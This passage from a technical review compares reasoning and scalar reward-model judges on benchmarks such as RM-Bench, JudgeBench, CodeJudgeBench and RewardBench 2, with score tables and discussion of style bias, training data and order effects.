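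| RM-R1, all data | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

On RewardBench, RM-R1 scores 5.6 points higher than the original model, and verdict-only training achieves 5.1 points of that gain. Reasoning adds only half a point over verdict-only training there, compared with 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB.

That order doesn't fit the usual summary well, because RMB is organised around helpfulness and harmlessness, not mathematics and code. One possible reason is that verdict-only training teaches habits that work on its own dataset but not on others. When the training data grew from 9,000 pairs to the full set, the verdict-only judge's RMB score fell by a point, while the reasoning judge's rose by a point. The paper gives only overall scores for this control, so the RM-Bench gain could be entirely in Math and Code or spread more evenly across categories.

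Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of reasoning. With the full data, RM-R1 also benefits from reinforcement learning, while the control learns by imitation. With 9,000 pairs, both judges learn by imitation, but the reasoning judge imitates explanations from Claude and o3, which contain information that a bare label doesn't.

### Better reasoning can move the Chat score

RM-R1's Chat score of about 75% isn't a ceiling. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, report 82.1% for a judge built on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. They first train QwQ with reinforcement learning on verdicts, then use the result to write several lines of reasoning for each training pair. They discard those that reach the wrong verdict and score the rest:

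R* = average token probability in the reasoning × average token probability in the answer

The original QwQ model is then trained to imitate the highest-scoring reasoning for each pair, and a last round of reinforcement learning concentrates on pairs it still gets wrong. The score favours reasoning to which the model assigns high probability, which isn't necessarily sound. When Chen and colleagues tested three other models, most of the benefit came from imitating reasoning that reached the right verdict. Choosing the highest-scoring example of such reasoning, rather than a random one, raised RewardBench averages by only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

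Their ablation also allows a rough comparison between a reasoning model and a chat model before either is trained as a judge. On RewardBench, QwQ-32B scores 95.3% on Chat, 80.5% on Chat Hard, 88.5% on Safety and 97.5% on Reasoning. The instruct model RM-R1 was built from scores half a point higher on Chat, but 6.2 points lower on Chat Hard, 1.7 lower on Safety and 11.2 lower on Reasoning. The models and prompts differ, but the pattern matches the 4B Qwen3 on/off comparison. Reinforcement learning on verdicts then lowered QwQ's Chat accuracy by 3.6 points, much as it had lowered RM-R1's.

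A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Human experts preferred one answer because it kept to the limit and named the product. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer but praised its emoji, its layout and the answer's claim to be under 100 characters. None of o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' four points, while the larger o3 matched three of them.

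The researchers turned this into a training signal. They used a language model to split human explanations into separate points and match each point to at most one of the judge's reasons. The judge's reward is its verdict score (1 or 0) multiplied by a second score, which is higher when the judge gives more of the human points and lists them earlier. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets zero. The controls are Qwen3 judges that also write reasons but are rewarded only for the verdict.

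| Judge | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonGRM, 32B | 82.1 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdict | 72.3 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdict and reasons | 75.7 | 95.7 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for verdict | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for verdict and reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |
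| RRM-32B | 66.6 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, not trained as a judge | 76.7 | 74.3 | 51.0 | 89.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |

(ReasonGRM's main table gives its overall score as 86.3%, but the four splits average 86.8%.)

Rewarding the reasons raised Chat by 3.4 points in the 14B model and 6.2 in the 30B model. Chat gained the most in the 30B model, where Math fell by 0.4 and Safety didn't change. Reasoning may do little for Chat when the reward depends only on the verdict, because a judge can earn it without looking for the error. Wang and colleagues found that the share of reasons that merely praised one answer rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only rewards and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. However, the better judges learned from human explanations that the controls never used, so some of their gain may come from the extra information.

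Strong reasoning ability isn't enough to score well on RM-Bench either. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than the Qwen models distilled from it, but without judge training it scores about the same as GPT-4o overall and close to chance on Code. In the same table, it scores 92.9% on JudgeBench's Coding split, so its low RM-Bench score may be partly due to the prompt or the way the test was run.

### What the style levels add

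RM-Bench has three style levels, ranging from Easy, where style favours the correct answer, to Hard, where style favours the wrong one. Scores at each level show where the reasoning judges gain their lead.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 |
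| RM-R1, Instruct version, 32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 32B | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |
| ReasonGRM, 32B | 90.1 | 88.5 | 81.8 |

INF-ORM beats all the reasoning judges on Easy. Compared with the DeepSeek version of RM-R1, it is 2.3 points ahead on Easy, 9.3 behind on Normal and 31.9 behind on Hard. Most of RM-R1's 13-point overall lead therefore comes from Hard, where style favours the wrong answer. The 9.3-point lead on Normal is better evidence that RM-R1 judges content more accurately, because both answers have the same style there.

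A judge can score well on Hard by preferring short, plain answers rather than by ignoring style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, appears to do this. It scores 69.4% on Hard but 57.5% on Easy, and it is near chance on Math and Code. The 32B reasoning judges score well at every level, so a preference for plain answers can't explain their results.

A judge that reasons at length can still be swayed by style. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. The correct answer is one sentence, while the wrong one is long and formatted, and says the education takes two to three years before mentioning a requirement that takes about five. QwQ-32B's reasoning identified the conflict and switched between the two answers several times, but the model still chose the long one for its detail. After judge training, it chose the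 short one.

Style also makes the Chat scores harder to interpret. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's 69.5% on Chat is the average of 94.7% on Easy, 80.0% on Normal and 33.9% on Hard. When the two responses match in style, as they do in Normal, this scalar model already finds four in five of the planted errors. *RM-R1* and *ReasonGRM* report Easy, Normal and Hard scores only for the four splits combined, so a better Chat score could mean that the judge catches more errors, is less swayed by formatting, or both.

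### Scalar reward models catch up

Compared with the older Skywork model, the DeepSeek version of RM-R1 gains 31.2 points on Math, 19.6 on Code and 4.7 on Chat, and loses 0.3 on Safety. The older model's training data may explain part of the gap on Math and Code, so the gap alone doesn't show that these categories need written reasoning.

RM-R1 reports a flaw in about 30% of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, mostly in mathematics and code. In these pairs, every rejected answer and no accepted answer contained a marker that opens a turn of conversation. A scalar model could learn to pick the right answer by spotting the marker, without following the mathematics. RM-R1 was trained without these pairs.

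Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, show how far better data can take a scalar model. They trained eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. All eight use the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective. Those built on Qwen3 score as follows on RM-Bench:

| Parameters | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74.4 |
| 1.7B | 78.7 |
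| 4B | 81.6 |
| 8B | 82.6 |

The 8B model beats the 32B Instruct version of RM-R1 (79.1%) and comes close to the DeepSeek version, whose 83.9% was the highest of the earlier RM-Bench results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues list. They also say that their strongest 8B model beats every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they use.

Safety alone can't explain these scores. RM-Bench's overall score is the average of its four splits, so even with 100% on Safety, the Qwen3-based 8B model would need to average 76.8% on Chat, Math and Code to reach its overall score. The older Skywork model averages 61.5% on those three, and the Instruct version of RM-R1 averages 74.1%. Small differences between papers still call for caution, because reported scores for the same model can vary. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 75.4% on RM-Bench for INF-ORM and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while *RM-R1* reports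 70.9% and 61.0%.

So a judge doesn't need to write out its reasoning to score well on RM-Bench. Much of the work that a reasoning judge does for each new item may have been done earlier, when the training data was labelled. In the first phase of labelling, human annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code before deciding which answer was better. Groups of language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide and combining several verdicts.

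Overlap between the training data and RM-Bench is another possible explanation. The 40 million pairs come from public datasets, and RM-Bench also takes many of its prompts from public collections. A model that had seen the same or similar problems could do well without being able to check an unfamiliar solution.

The reasoning judges in this comparison were also trained on much less data. RM-R1 used about 72,000 pairs, roughly 1/360 of the 26 million used for the new Skywork models. The Skywork results show that data can make up for a lack of written reasoning on this benchmark, but they don't show how a reasoning judge would do with the same amount of data.

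## How large is the gain when one answer is objectively right?

On RM-Bench, a scalar model with enough training data came close to the best reasoning judges. JudgeBench is a harder test of whether a judge can check an answer, because every wrong answer comes from a model that also got the same question right.

Tan and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, because they expected a model that can't answer a question reliably to have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both answers come from the same model, as in RM-Bench, so judges can't use authorship as a clue. This also avoids the effect of judges' tendency to favour their own writing, which would help or hurt a judge that had written only one of the answers.

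GPT-4o scored more than 50% with either prompt, even though it was judging its own answers. Random guessing would score about 25%, because the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore undersold GPT-4o in 2024 when they described it as only slightly better than random guessing.

### The four splits

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
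|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
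| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The largest gains are on Coding and Reasoning. At high effort, OpenAI's o3-mini beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 35.7 points on Coding and 23.5 on Reasoning, and it beats GPT-4o by more on both. The gains on the other two splits depend on the baseline. On Math, o3-mini leads Claude by 21.4 points and GPT-4o by 12.5. On Knowledge, it leads Claude by 5.2 points and GPT-4o by 16.9.

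Comparing o3-mini at low and high effort avoids having to choose a separate baseline. At high effort it judged 36 more pairs correctly: 20 in Reasoning, 7 in Coding, 7 in Knowledge and 2 in Math. This removed two-thirds of the errors on Reasoning and all of them on Coding, but only about one in eight on Knowledge. However, o3-mini reasons at every setting, so the comparison measures the effect of more reasoning, not the gain over a judge that doesn't reason.

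Reasoning helps less on Math here than the usual summary suggests, partly because judges without long reasoning already do well. GPT-4o got three-quarters of the pairs right, and the Skywork scalar model matched o3-mini at low effort. Scalar models have an easier test, because they score each answer separately and so their verdicts can't change with the order of the answers. On Coding, the same Skywork model and three of the other four scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%, which is what a scalar model would get by guessing.

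Four standard models also solved the problems themselves. They scored 5 to 27 points higher as judges than as solvers on Math, but 14 to 38 points lower on Coding. The scoring exaggerates the Coding gap because a judge has to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, while a solver has to be right only once. But judges faced the same requirement on Math and still did better. Mistakes in a written derivation may be fairly easy to spot, while a bug in a contest program may show only when the judge works through a particular input. If so, standard judges would have more to gain from reasoning on Coding.

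Reasoning models do worst on Knowledge, where DeepSeek-R1 even trails Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions cover subjects such as law, and a judge that doesn't know a legal rule usually can't derive it. But the split also includes mathematics and physics, where working through the problem should help. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) tests several ways of having a judge score answers criterion by criterion. Most of them got at least ten of the eleven pairs right in each of those two subjects. This is weak evidence because there are so few pairs, but it fits the idea that the remaining Knowledge errors come mostly from subjects that depend on recall.

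A comparison of more closely matched judges shows no gain from reasoning on JudgeBench. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ordinary Llama models with versions of them that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On JudgeBench, the reasoning version scored 30.5% at 8B, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary model, and 46.0% at 70B, compared with 48.6%. Those losses are only six and nine pairs. But the same reasoning versions gained 15.3 and 11.3 points on RM-Bench, so learning to reason by imitation can help a lot on one benchmark and not at all on another.

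Training the Llama models specifically to reason as judges worked better. The resulting J1 models scored 42.0% and 60.0% on JudgeBench, gains of 9.7 and 11.4 points over the ordinary models. These comparisons did not include a model trained to judge without reasoning, so some of the gain may come from judge training rather than reasoning. Similar training added only 0.6 points to Qwen3-32B, which already reasoned at length and scored 70.8%.

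### Judging code without running it

JudgeBench has only 42 Coding pairs. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built a set of 5,352 pairs from programming contest problems, using newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the answers. It covers three tasks:

- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge sees a problem and two programs, one of which passes all the tests.
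- **Code repair (2,409).** The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes.
- **Test generation (840).** The judge sees a problem and two test cases, each with an input and a claimed output, and has to pick the one whose output is right.

The judge can't run code. Jiang and colleagues show it each pair in both orders and average the results, so guessing scores 50%, unlike on JudgeBench.

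| Judge | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without long reasoning* | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.32 | 65.90 | 53.15 | 59.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.87 | 61.25 | 51.49 | 57.20 |
| Self-Taught-70B, trained as a judge | 57.42 | 59.92 | 51.73 | 56.36 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, trained as a judge | 59.46 | 59.30 | 49.17 | 55.98 |
| *With long reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.23 | 71.52 | 54.05 | 65.60 |
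| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.05 | 69.63 | 66.43 | 67.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.89 | 75.05 | 67.32 | 72.42 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.89 | 78.21 | 74.11 | 76.40 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.15 | 83.33 | 77.32 | 79.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.98 | 84.93 | 79.46 | 82.12 |

Qwen3-8B beats both 70B judges by more than nine points on average, even though Self-Taught-70B also writes some reasoning before its verdict. Nearly all of that lead comes from generation and repair. On tests, Qwen3-8B scores only a few points above chance.

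Test generation seems to require the most reasoning, because the judge has no program to inspect and has to derive the correct output from the problem statement. The standard judges score close to chance on this task, while the larger reasoning judges score between 66% and 79%.

Some of these gaps arise because the reasoning models are newer and stronger. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off, so the table has no direct on/off comparison. The closest comparison is between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which are the same size and come from the same model family. R1-Distill, the reasoning model, leads by 8.2 points on generation, 8.4 on repair and 14.9 on tests, even though Qwen2.5-Coder had extra training on code. Those gains are probably a better guide to what reasoning adds than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 23-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

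### When judge training doesn't help

Jiang and colleagues found that RM-R1-32B averaged 62.6%, lower than Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, two general reasoning models of the same size. Those models have different starting points, so a fairer comparison is with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model RM-R1-32B started from. Judge training lowered that model's average by 5.1 points. Its scores fell by 1.3 points on generation, 5.7 on repair and 8.3 on tests.

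At 14B, three models share a starting point but had different further training:

| Model | Further training | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.15 | 69.03 | 60.95 | 64.71 |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging | 65.48 | 67.79 | 55.95 | 63.07 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Writing code | 65.93 | 68.47 | 63.51 | 65.97 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving mathematics, then code problems | 72.90 | 74.16 | 74.76 | 73.94 |

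The model trained to solve mathematics and code problems became a much better judge of code than the one trained to judge. But learning to solve problems doesn't guarantee a large gain in judging, since DeepCoder barely improved.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that judge-training datasets contain too little code and focus too much on general preferences. That may be part of the explanation, but about two-thirds of RM-R1's training pairs involved mathematics, code or other reasoning tasks. RM-R1 also used its own prompt, while the general models used one that tells the judge to write a reference answer first.

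### What still misleads reasoning judges

Some judges' accuracy still changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Reasoning made the small Qwen3 judge's code and math verdicts on RewardBench much more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee consistency on harder code.

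Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the programs. When shown the code without any surrounding text, QwQ-32B got 88% right on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 61% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 12 judges in this test averaged 79% and 62%. Gemini's failed programs may contain subtler mistakes, though a judge could also be responding to coding style.

Judges also appear to use clues outside the code. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, the 12 judges averaged 65.4% when they saw the full response, 62.1% with only the code, and 60.8% with the code stripped of comments. An explanation may help a judge follow the program, or hesitant wording may reveal that the program is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, did slightly better on its own answers without the explanation.

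Each pair also has a difficulty label of easy, medium or hard, based on how many of the top judges got it right. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 36.6% on hard generation pairs, well below both chance and the 50.7% of AceCodeRM-7B, a small scalar model. The hard group contains the pairs that strong judges tend to get wrong, so this score doesn't mean reasoning made the model worse than guessing in general. It does suggest that reasoning judges share some mistakes, which combining their verdicts wouldn't fix.

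Scoring programs one at a time worked badly. When judges marked each program from one to five, many of them gave both programs the same mark in roughly half the pairs. Two programs that look almost equally good can easily tie, even if only one works.

### Science, mathematics and code in PPE

The correctness half of PPE allows a comparison across subjects, and Whitehouse and colleagues report J1's scores for each. They trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. About 17,000 use everyday prompts, and the rejected answer responds to an altered version of the prompt, much like the traps in LLMBar. The other 5,000 use MATH problems, with an incorrect solution as the rejected answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for correct verdicts, with a further reward for being correct whichever answer comes first.

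One example shows what J1 learned to do. The problem is to add up each two-number subset of the numbers 1 to 6 and total the results. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so J1 calculates the answer as 5 × 21 = 105. It then checks the two solutions it is judging against 105 and finds the addition error in the wrong one.

At a 2026 conference, Whitehouse and colleagues presented these results:

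| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA (science) | MBPP-Plus (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, standard | 72.1 | 73.1 | 61.2 | 59.6 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 79.0 | 86.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 75.6 | 85.2 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | 85.0 | 94.3 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (scalar) | 68.8 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 68.8 |

Training Llama as a reasoning judge removed nearly half its errors on MATH, a quarter on MMLU-Pro, a sixth on MBPP-Plus and an eighth on GPQA. The large gain on MATH fits the usual summary, but J1's training data also included MATH problems, with no comparable set of science or code problems. The gain on IFEval, the instruction-following part, was 5.0 points.

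Reasoning alone can give uneven results. Without judge training, Qwen3-32B beat the much larger Llama model by 12.1 points on MATH but trailed it by 7.6 on GPQA and 3.7 on MBPP-Plus. Judge training then raised its GPQA score by 15 points. The training pairs were everyday prompts and mathematics, so they probably didn't add much scientific knowledge. More likely, training improved how the model used knowledge it already had when comparing answers. A low score on a knowledge test therefore doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

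The results on MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python exercises, are almost the opposite of those on JudgeBench Coding. The scalar DeepSeek model beats both J1 judges. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B does slightly better, at 69.1%, though it scored exactly 50% on JudgeBench Coding. In mathematics, its score instead falls from 83.9% on JudgeBench to 46.2% on PPE, which adds to the suspicion that it judges solutions partly by their style.

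The PPE scores also look higher than they would under JudgeBench's rule. J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask scores 76.8% when it sees each pair in one order, but it is right in both orders on only 67.0% of pairs.

### Are these splits still hard?

JudgeBench Coding no longer separates the strongest judges. o3-mini got all 42 pairs right at high effort, and Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to perfect on the same split. Math and Reasoning also leave little room for improvement. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (April 2026) reports scores from 82% to 91% on the Math pairs and from 86% to 96% on the Reasoning pairs, depending on how the judge scores answers. These differences come from the scoring method, so they don't show how much reasoning contributes.

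Results for the same judge also vary between papers. DeepSeek-R1 scores 73.1% on JudgeBench in Tan and colleagues' tests but 68.9% in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests. Whitehouse and colleagues report 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, while Tan and colleagues report 80.9% for the smaller o3-mini at high effort. Prompts and reasoning settings can evidently change a score by several points.

Judges had more room to improve on CodeJudgeBench in 2025, when the best average was 82.1%. Its hardest version requires a judge to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one in a group of five attempts. On groups written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at 44.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.5%. On groups written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.9%.

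Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures can't show how well today's best judges would do. The large gap between the two sets of programs suggests that this kind of benchmark stays hard only if its makers keep replacing the answers with ones from newer models.

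## Does reasoning help to judge instruction following and factual accuracy?

In mathematics and code, a worked solution or a test suite can confirm the right answer. Only some instructions about how to write an answer can be checked so clearly. Suppose a shop has a model write to a customer whose parcel is late, and tells it to "use exactly three bullet points" and "keep it friendly". A judge can check the first instruction by counting, but the second takes interpretation. One reader may find "Oh dear, your parcel has gone wandering!" warm, while another, remembering that the customer is annoyed, may find it flippant, and rereading the sentence won't settle which of them is right.

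*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) calls these Numeric and Style constraints. Even a constraint that a program could check may be hard for a language model. One item asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two sentences, but "near", "lone" and "tree" each contain an "e". A model reads tokens instead of letters, so it may have to spell the words out to notice, and a judge that answers immediately can't do that.

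Factual accuracy also falls in between. A date is right or wrong, but a judge usually needs to have learned it already, because it can't work out a date by reasoning the way it can work out a sum.

### What the RewardBench 2 items ask of a judge

For Precise Instruction Following, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each user's prompt. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The correct answer complies, and the three wrong ones leave some sentences without an emoji. All four answers come from the same model, because otherwise a judge might have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and a good one that doesn't. A program has to be able to check every constraint, so the split doesn't include constraints like "keep it friendly".

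Some wrong answers in the Factuality category contain a model's ordinary mistakes, while others come from models told to insert subtle errors. One answer about cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the best answer from each set of four. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They found that reward models catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

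The Focus category uses the same method as LLMBar, the source of most of the Chat Hard category. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers instead discuss its effects on international relations, its effects on the environment, and changes in American public opinion. These answers could be entirely accurate without addressing the question, so the judge has to compare each one with what the user asked.

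Guessing scores 25% on these items, and a judge that could always rule out one wrong answer before guessing would score 33%.

### One model with thinking on and off

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Beyond Rubrics*, running Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on all six splits except Ties. They set aside 100 items from each split for another experiment and averaged three runs on the rest.

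| Split (items tested) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (83) | 59.04 | 85.14 | +26.10 | −64% |
| Precise Instruction Following (60) | 30.00 | 46.67 | +16.67 | −24% |
| Focus (395) | 74.35 | 82.87 | +8.52 | −33% |
| Factuality (375) | 52.18 | 57.60 | +5.42 | −11% |
| Safety (350) | 69.62 | 65.62 | −4.00 | +13% |

Precise Instruction Following has the second-largest gain, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning does nothing for instruction following. But the gain is only ten items. Without thinking, the judge got 18 of the 60 items right, and guessing would get 15. With thinking, it got 28 right, which is still less than half.

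The Focus gain is consistent with the earlier results on Chat Hard, where Qwen3-8B gained 16.57 points in the same study. LLMBar kept the pairs that fooled earlier judges, while Focus had no such filter, so judges probably made fewer mistakes on Focus for reasoning to correct.

Factuality gained least among the splits that improved, which fits the weak results on JudgeBench's Knowledge split.

Qwen3-8B's RM-Bench results in *Beyond Rubrics* look mislabelled. Its scores with and without thinking differ by at most 0.6 points on every split, including Math, so the thinking mode may not have been on. The RewardBench 2 results don't have this problem, since a 26-point gain on Math would be hard to explain if thinking had been off.

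Results on how thinking affects writing answers don't carry over to judging them. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested how well five Qwen3 models follow the IFEval constraints. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which they obeyed every constraint by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points (1.30 for Qwen3-8B). The constraints differ from those in RewardBench 2, but thinking can apparently make the same model slightly worse at following such constraints and better at noticing when another model breaks them.

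### Can written guidance do the same job?

Yue and colleagues also gave the judge written guidance. In some runs, the judge received a rubric that a model wrote for each prompt. In others, it received an "evaluation skill", a set of instructions for a whole split that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote after analyzing the 100 items set aside. The table shows how much thinking added under each kind of guidance.

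| Guidance | Factuality | Focus | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.42 | +8.52 | +16.67 | +26.10 | −4.00 |
| Rubric by the judge itself | +7.52 | +6.45 | +12.00 | +21.05 | +2.76 |
| Rubric by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +4.62 | +3.13 | +0.56 | +16.47 | +2.86 |
| Evaluation skill | +4.80 | +6.49 | +4.44 | +13.25 | +1.53 |

Reasoning gives a small but steady gain on Factuality. Its gain on Precise Instruction Following almost disappears with DeepSeek's rubrics, which raised the non-thinking judge's score from 30.00% to 41.11% and lowered the thinking judge's from 46.67% to 41.67%. Those changes amount to about seven and three items, respectively, so they may not hold up on a larger set.

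As on Chat Hard, a judge can have a suitable rubric and still apply it incorrectly. Yue and colleagues examined cases where a judge failed using its own rubrics, and they traced many failures on Precise Instruction Following and Math to errors in checking rather than to the rubrics.

On Factuality, adding the skill helped more than turning on thinking. The non-thinking judge scored 64.27% with the skill, while the thinking judge scored 57.60% without it and 69.07% with it. The skill instructs the judge to reject an answer with an invented detail, however polished, and to prefer a short correct answer to a long one with an error. If these instructions explain the gain, some of the judge's mistakes came from rewarding detail rather than from lack of knowledge. The skill may also have taught the judge the criteria for errors that GPT-4o and Claude used when labelling the items. It also has the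 judge assess each answer in turn before choosing, so some of the gain could come from the extra written reasoning, even with thinking mode off.

A better model can matter more than guidance or thinking. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 75.29% on Factuality and 63.33% on Precise Instruction Following without either.

### Comparing different models on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compare different models on their leaderboard and don't say which of the language models reasoned before answering. The top entry is a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It scores 9.1 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Factuality, 4.4 higher on Precise Instruction Following and 17.9 higher on Focus, but 12.2 lower on Math.

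Training data could also explain why the general language model is ahead only in mathematics, a pattern that seems to match the usual summary. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models from one 8B base model. The best one trained on Skywork's preference data scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the best one trained on Tulu's data scored 71.3% and 74.3%. The choice of data therefore changed the Focus score by 22 points in models that write no reasoning.

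Judges trained to reason did poorly on Precise Instruction Following in Yue and colleagues' tests. RRM-32B scored 35.00%. RRM-7B scored 20.56% and the 7B DeepSeek version of RM-R1 scored 21.67%, both below chance. The 7B Instruct version of RM-R1 reached 36.67% but trailed the DeepSeek version by 17 points on Math, a trade-off similar to the one between the two versions on other benchmarks. Yue and colleagues gave every judge the same prompt instead of the one it was trained with, which may have lowered all these scores.

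### Tests devoted to instruction following

Training as a reasoning judge raised the score of Whitehouse and colleagues' Llama judge by 5.0 points on the 512 prompts of PPE's IFEval subset, less than half its gain on MATH.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) covers a much wider range of instructions, including ones about style and social situation. It contains 842 instructions, with about seven answers to each. Scripts checked which constraints each answer met where they could, and annotators checked the rest. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. The benchmark scores a judge's ranking by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it reverses every pair. People scored 0.755.

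The researchers switched thinking off in two hybrid models, Qwen3-32B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. Each model judged both by marking every constraint on a checklist and by comparing whole answers without a checklist.

| Judge and task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, checklist | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole answers | 0.106 | 0.129 |
| GLM-4.6, checklist | 0.284 | 0.422 |
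| GLM-4.6, whole answers | 0.253 | 0.270 |

Thinking helped in all four cases, but only GLM-4.6 with a checklist gained much. If there were no ties, the gains from thinking on whole answers would mean that the judge ordered about one more pair in a hundred correctly. Combining five verdicts raised Qwen3-32B's score on whole answers from 0.129 to 0.165, a larger gain than thinking had given. By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that combining verdicts hardly helped its small Qwen3 judge on RewardBench.

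The judges trained to reason did worse than Qwen3-32B here too. On whole answers, RRM-32B scored 0.072 and the DeepSeek version of RM-R1 scored 0.052. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 scored only 0.133, so success on RewardBench 2's countable constraints doesn't seem to extend to this broader set. Some preference models may do poorly even on the countable ones. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) attributes its poor IFEval results to its reward model, because such a model can't reliably detect whether an answer obeyed "do not use commas", but it offers this explanation after the fact and didn't measure the effect.

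Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models as judges, with reasoning off and on. Their benchmark has 653 constraints, and the judge has to say, one constraint at a time, whether the response meets it fully, partly or not at all.

| Judge | Accuracy, off → on | Macro-F1, off → on | Unstable verdicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
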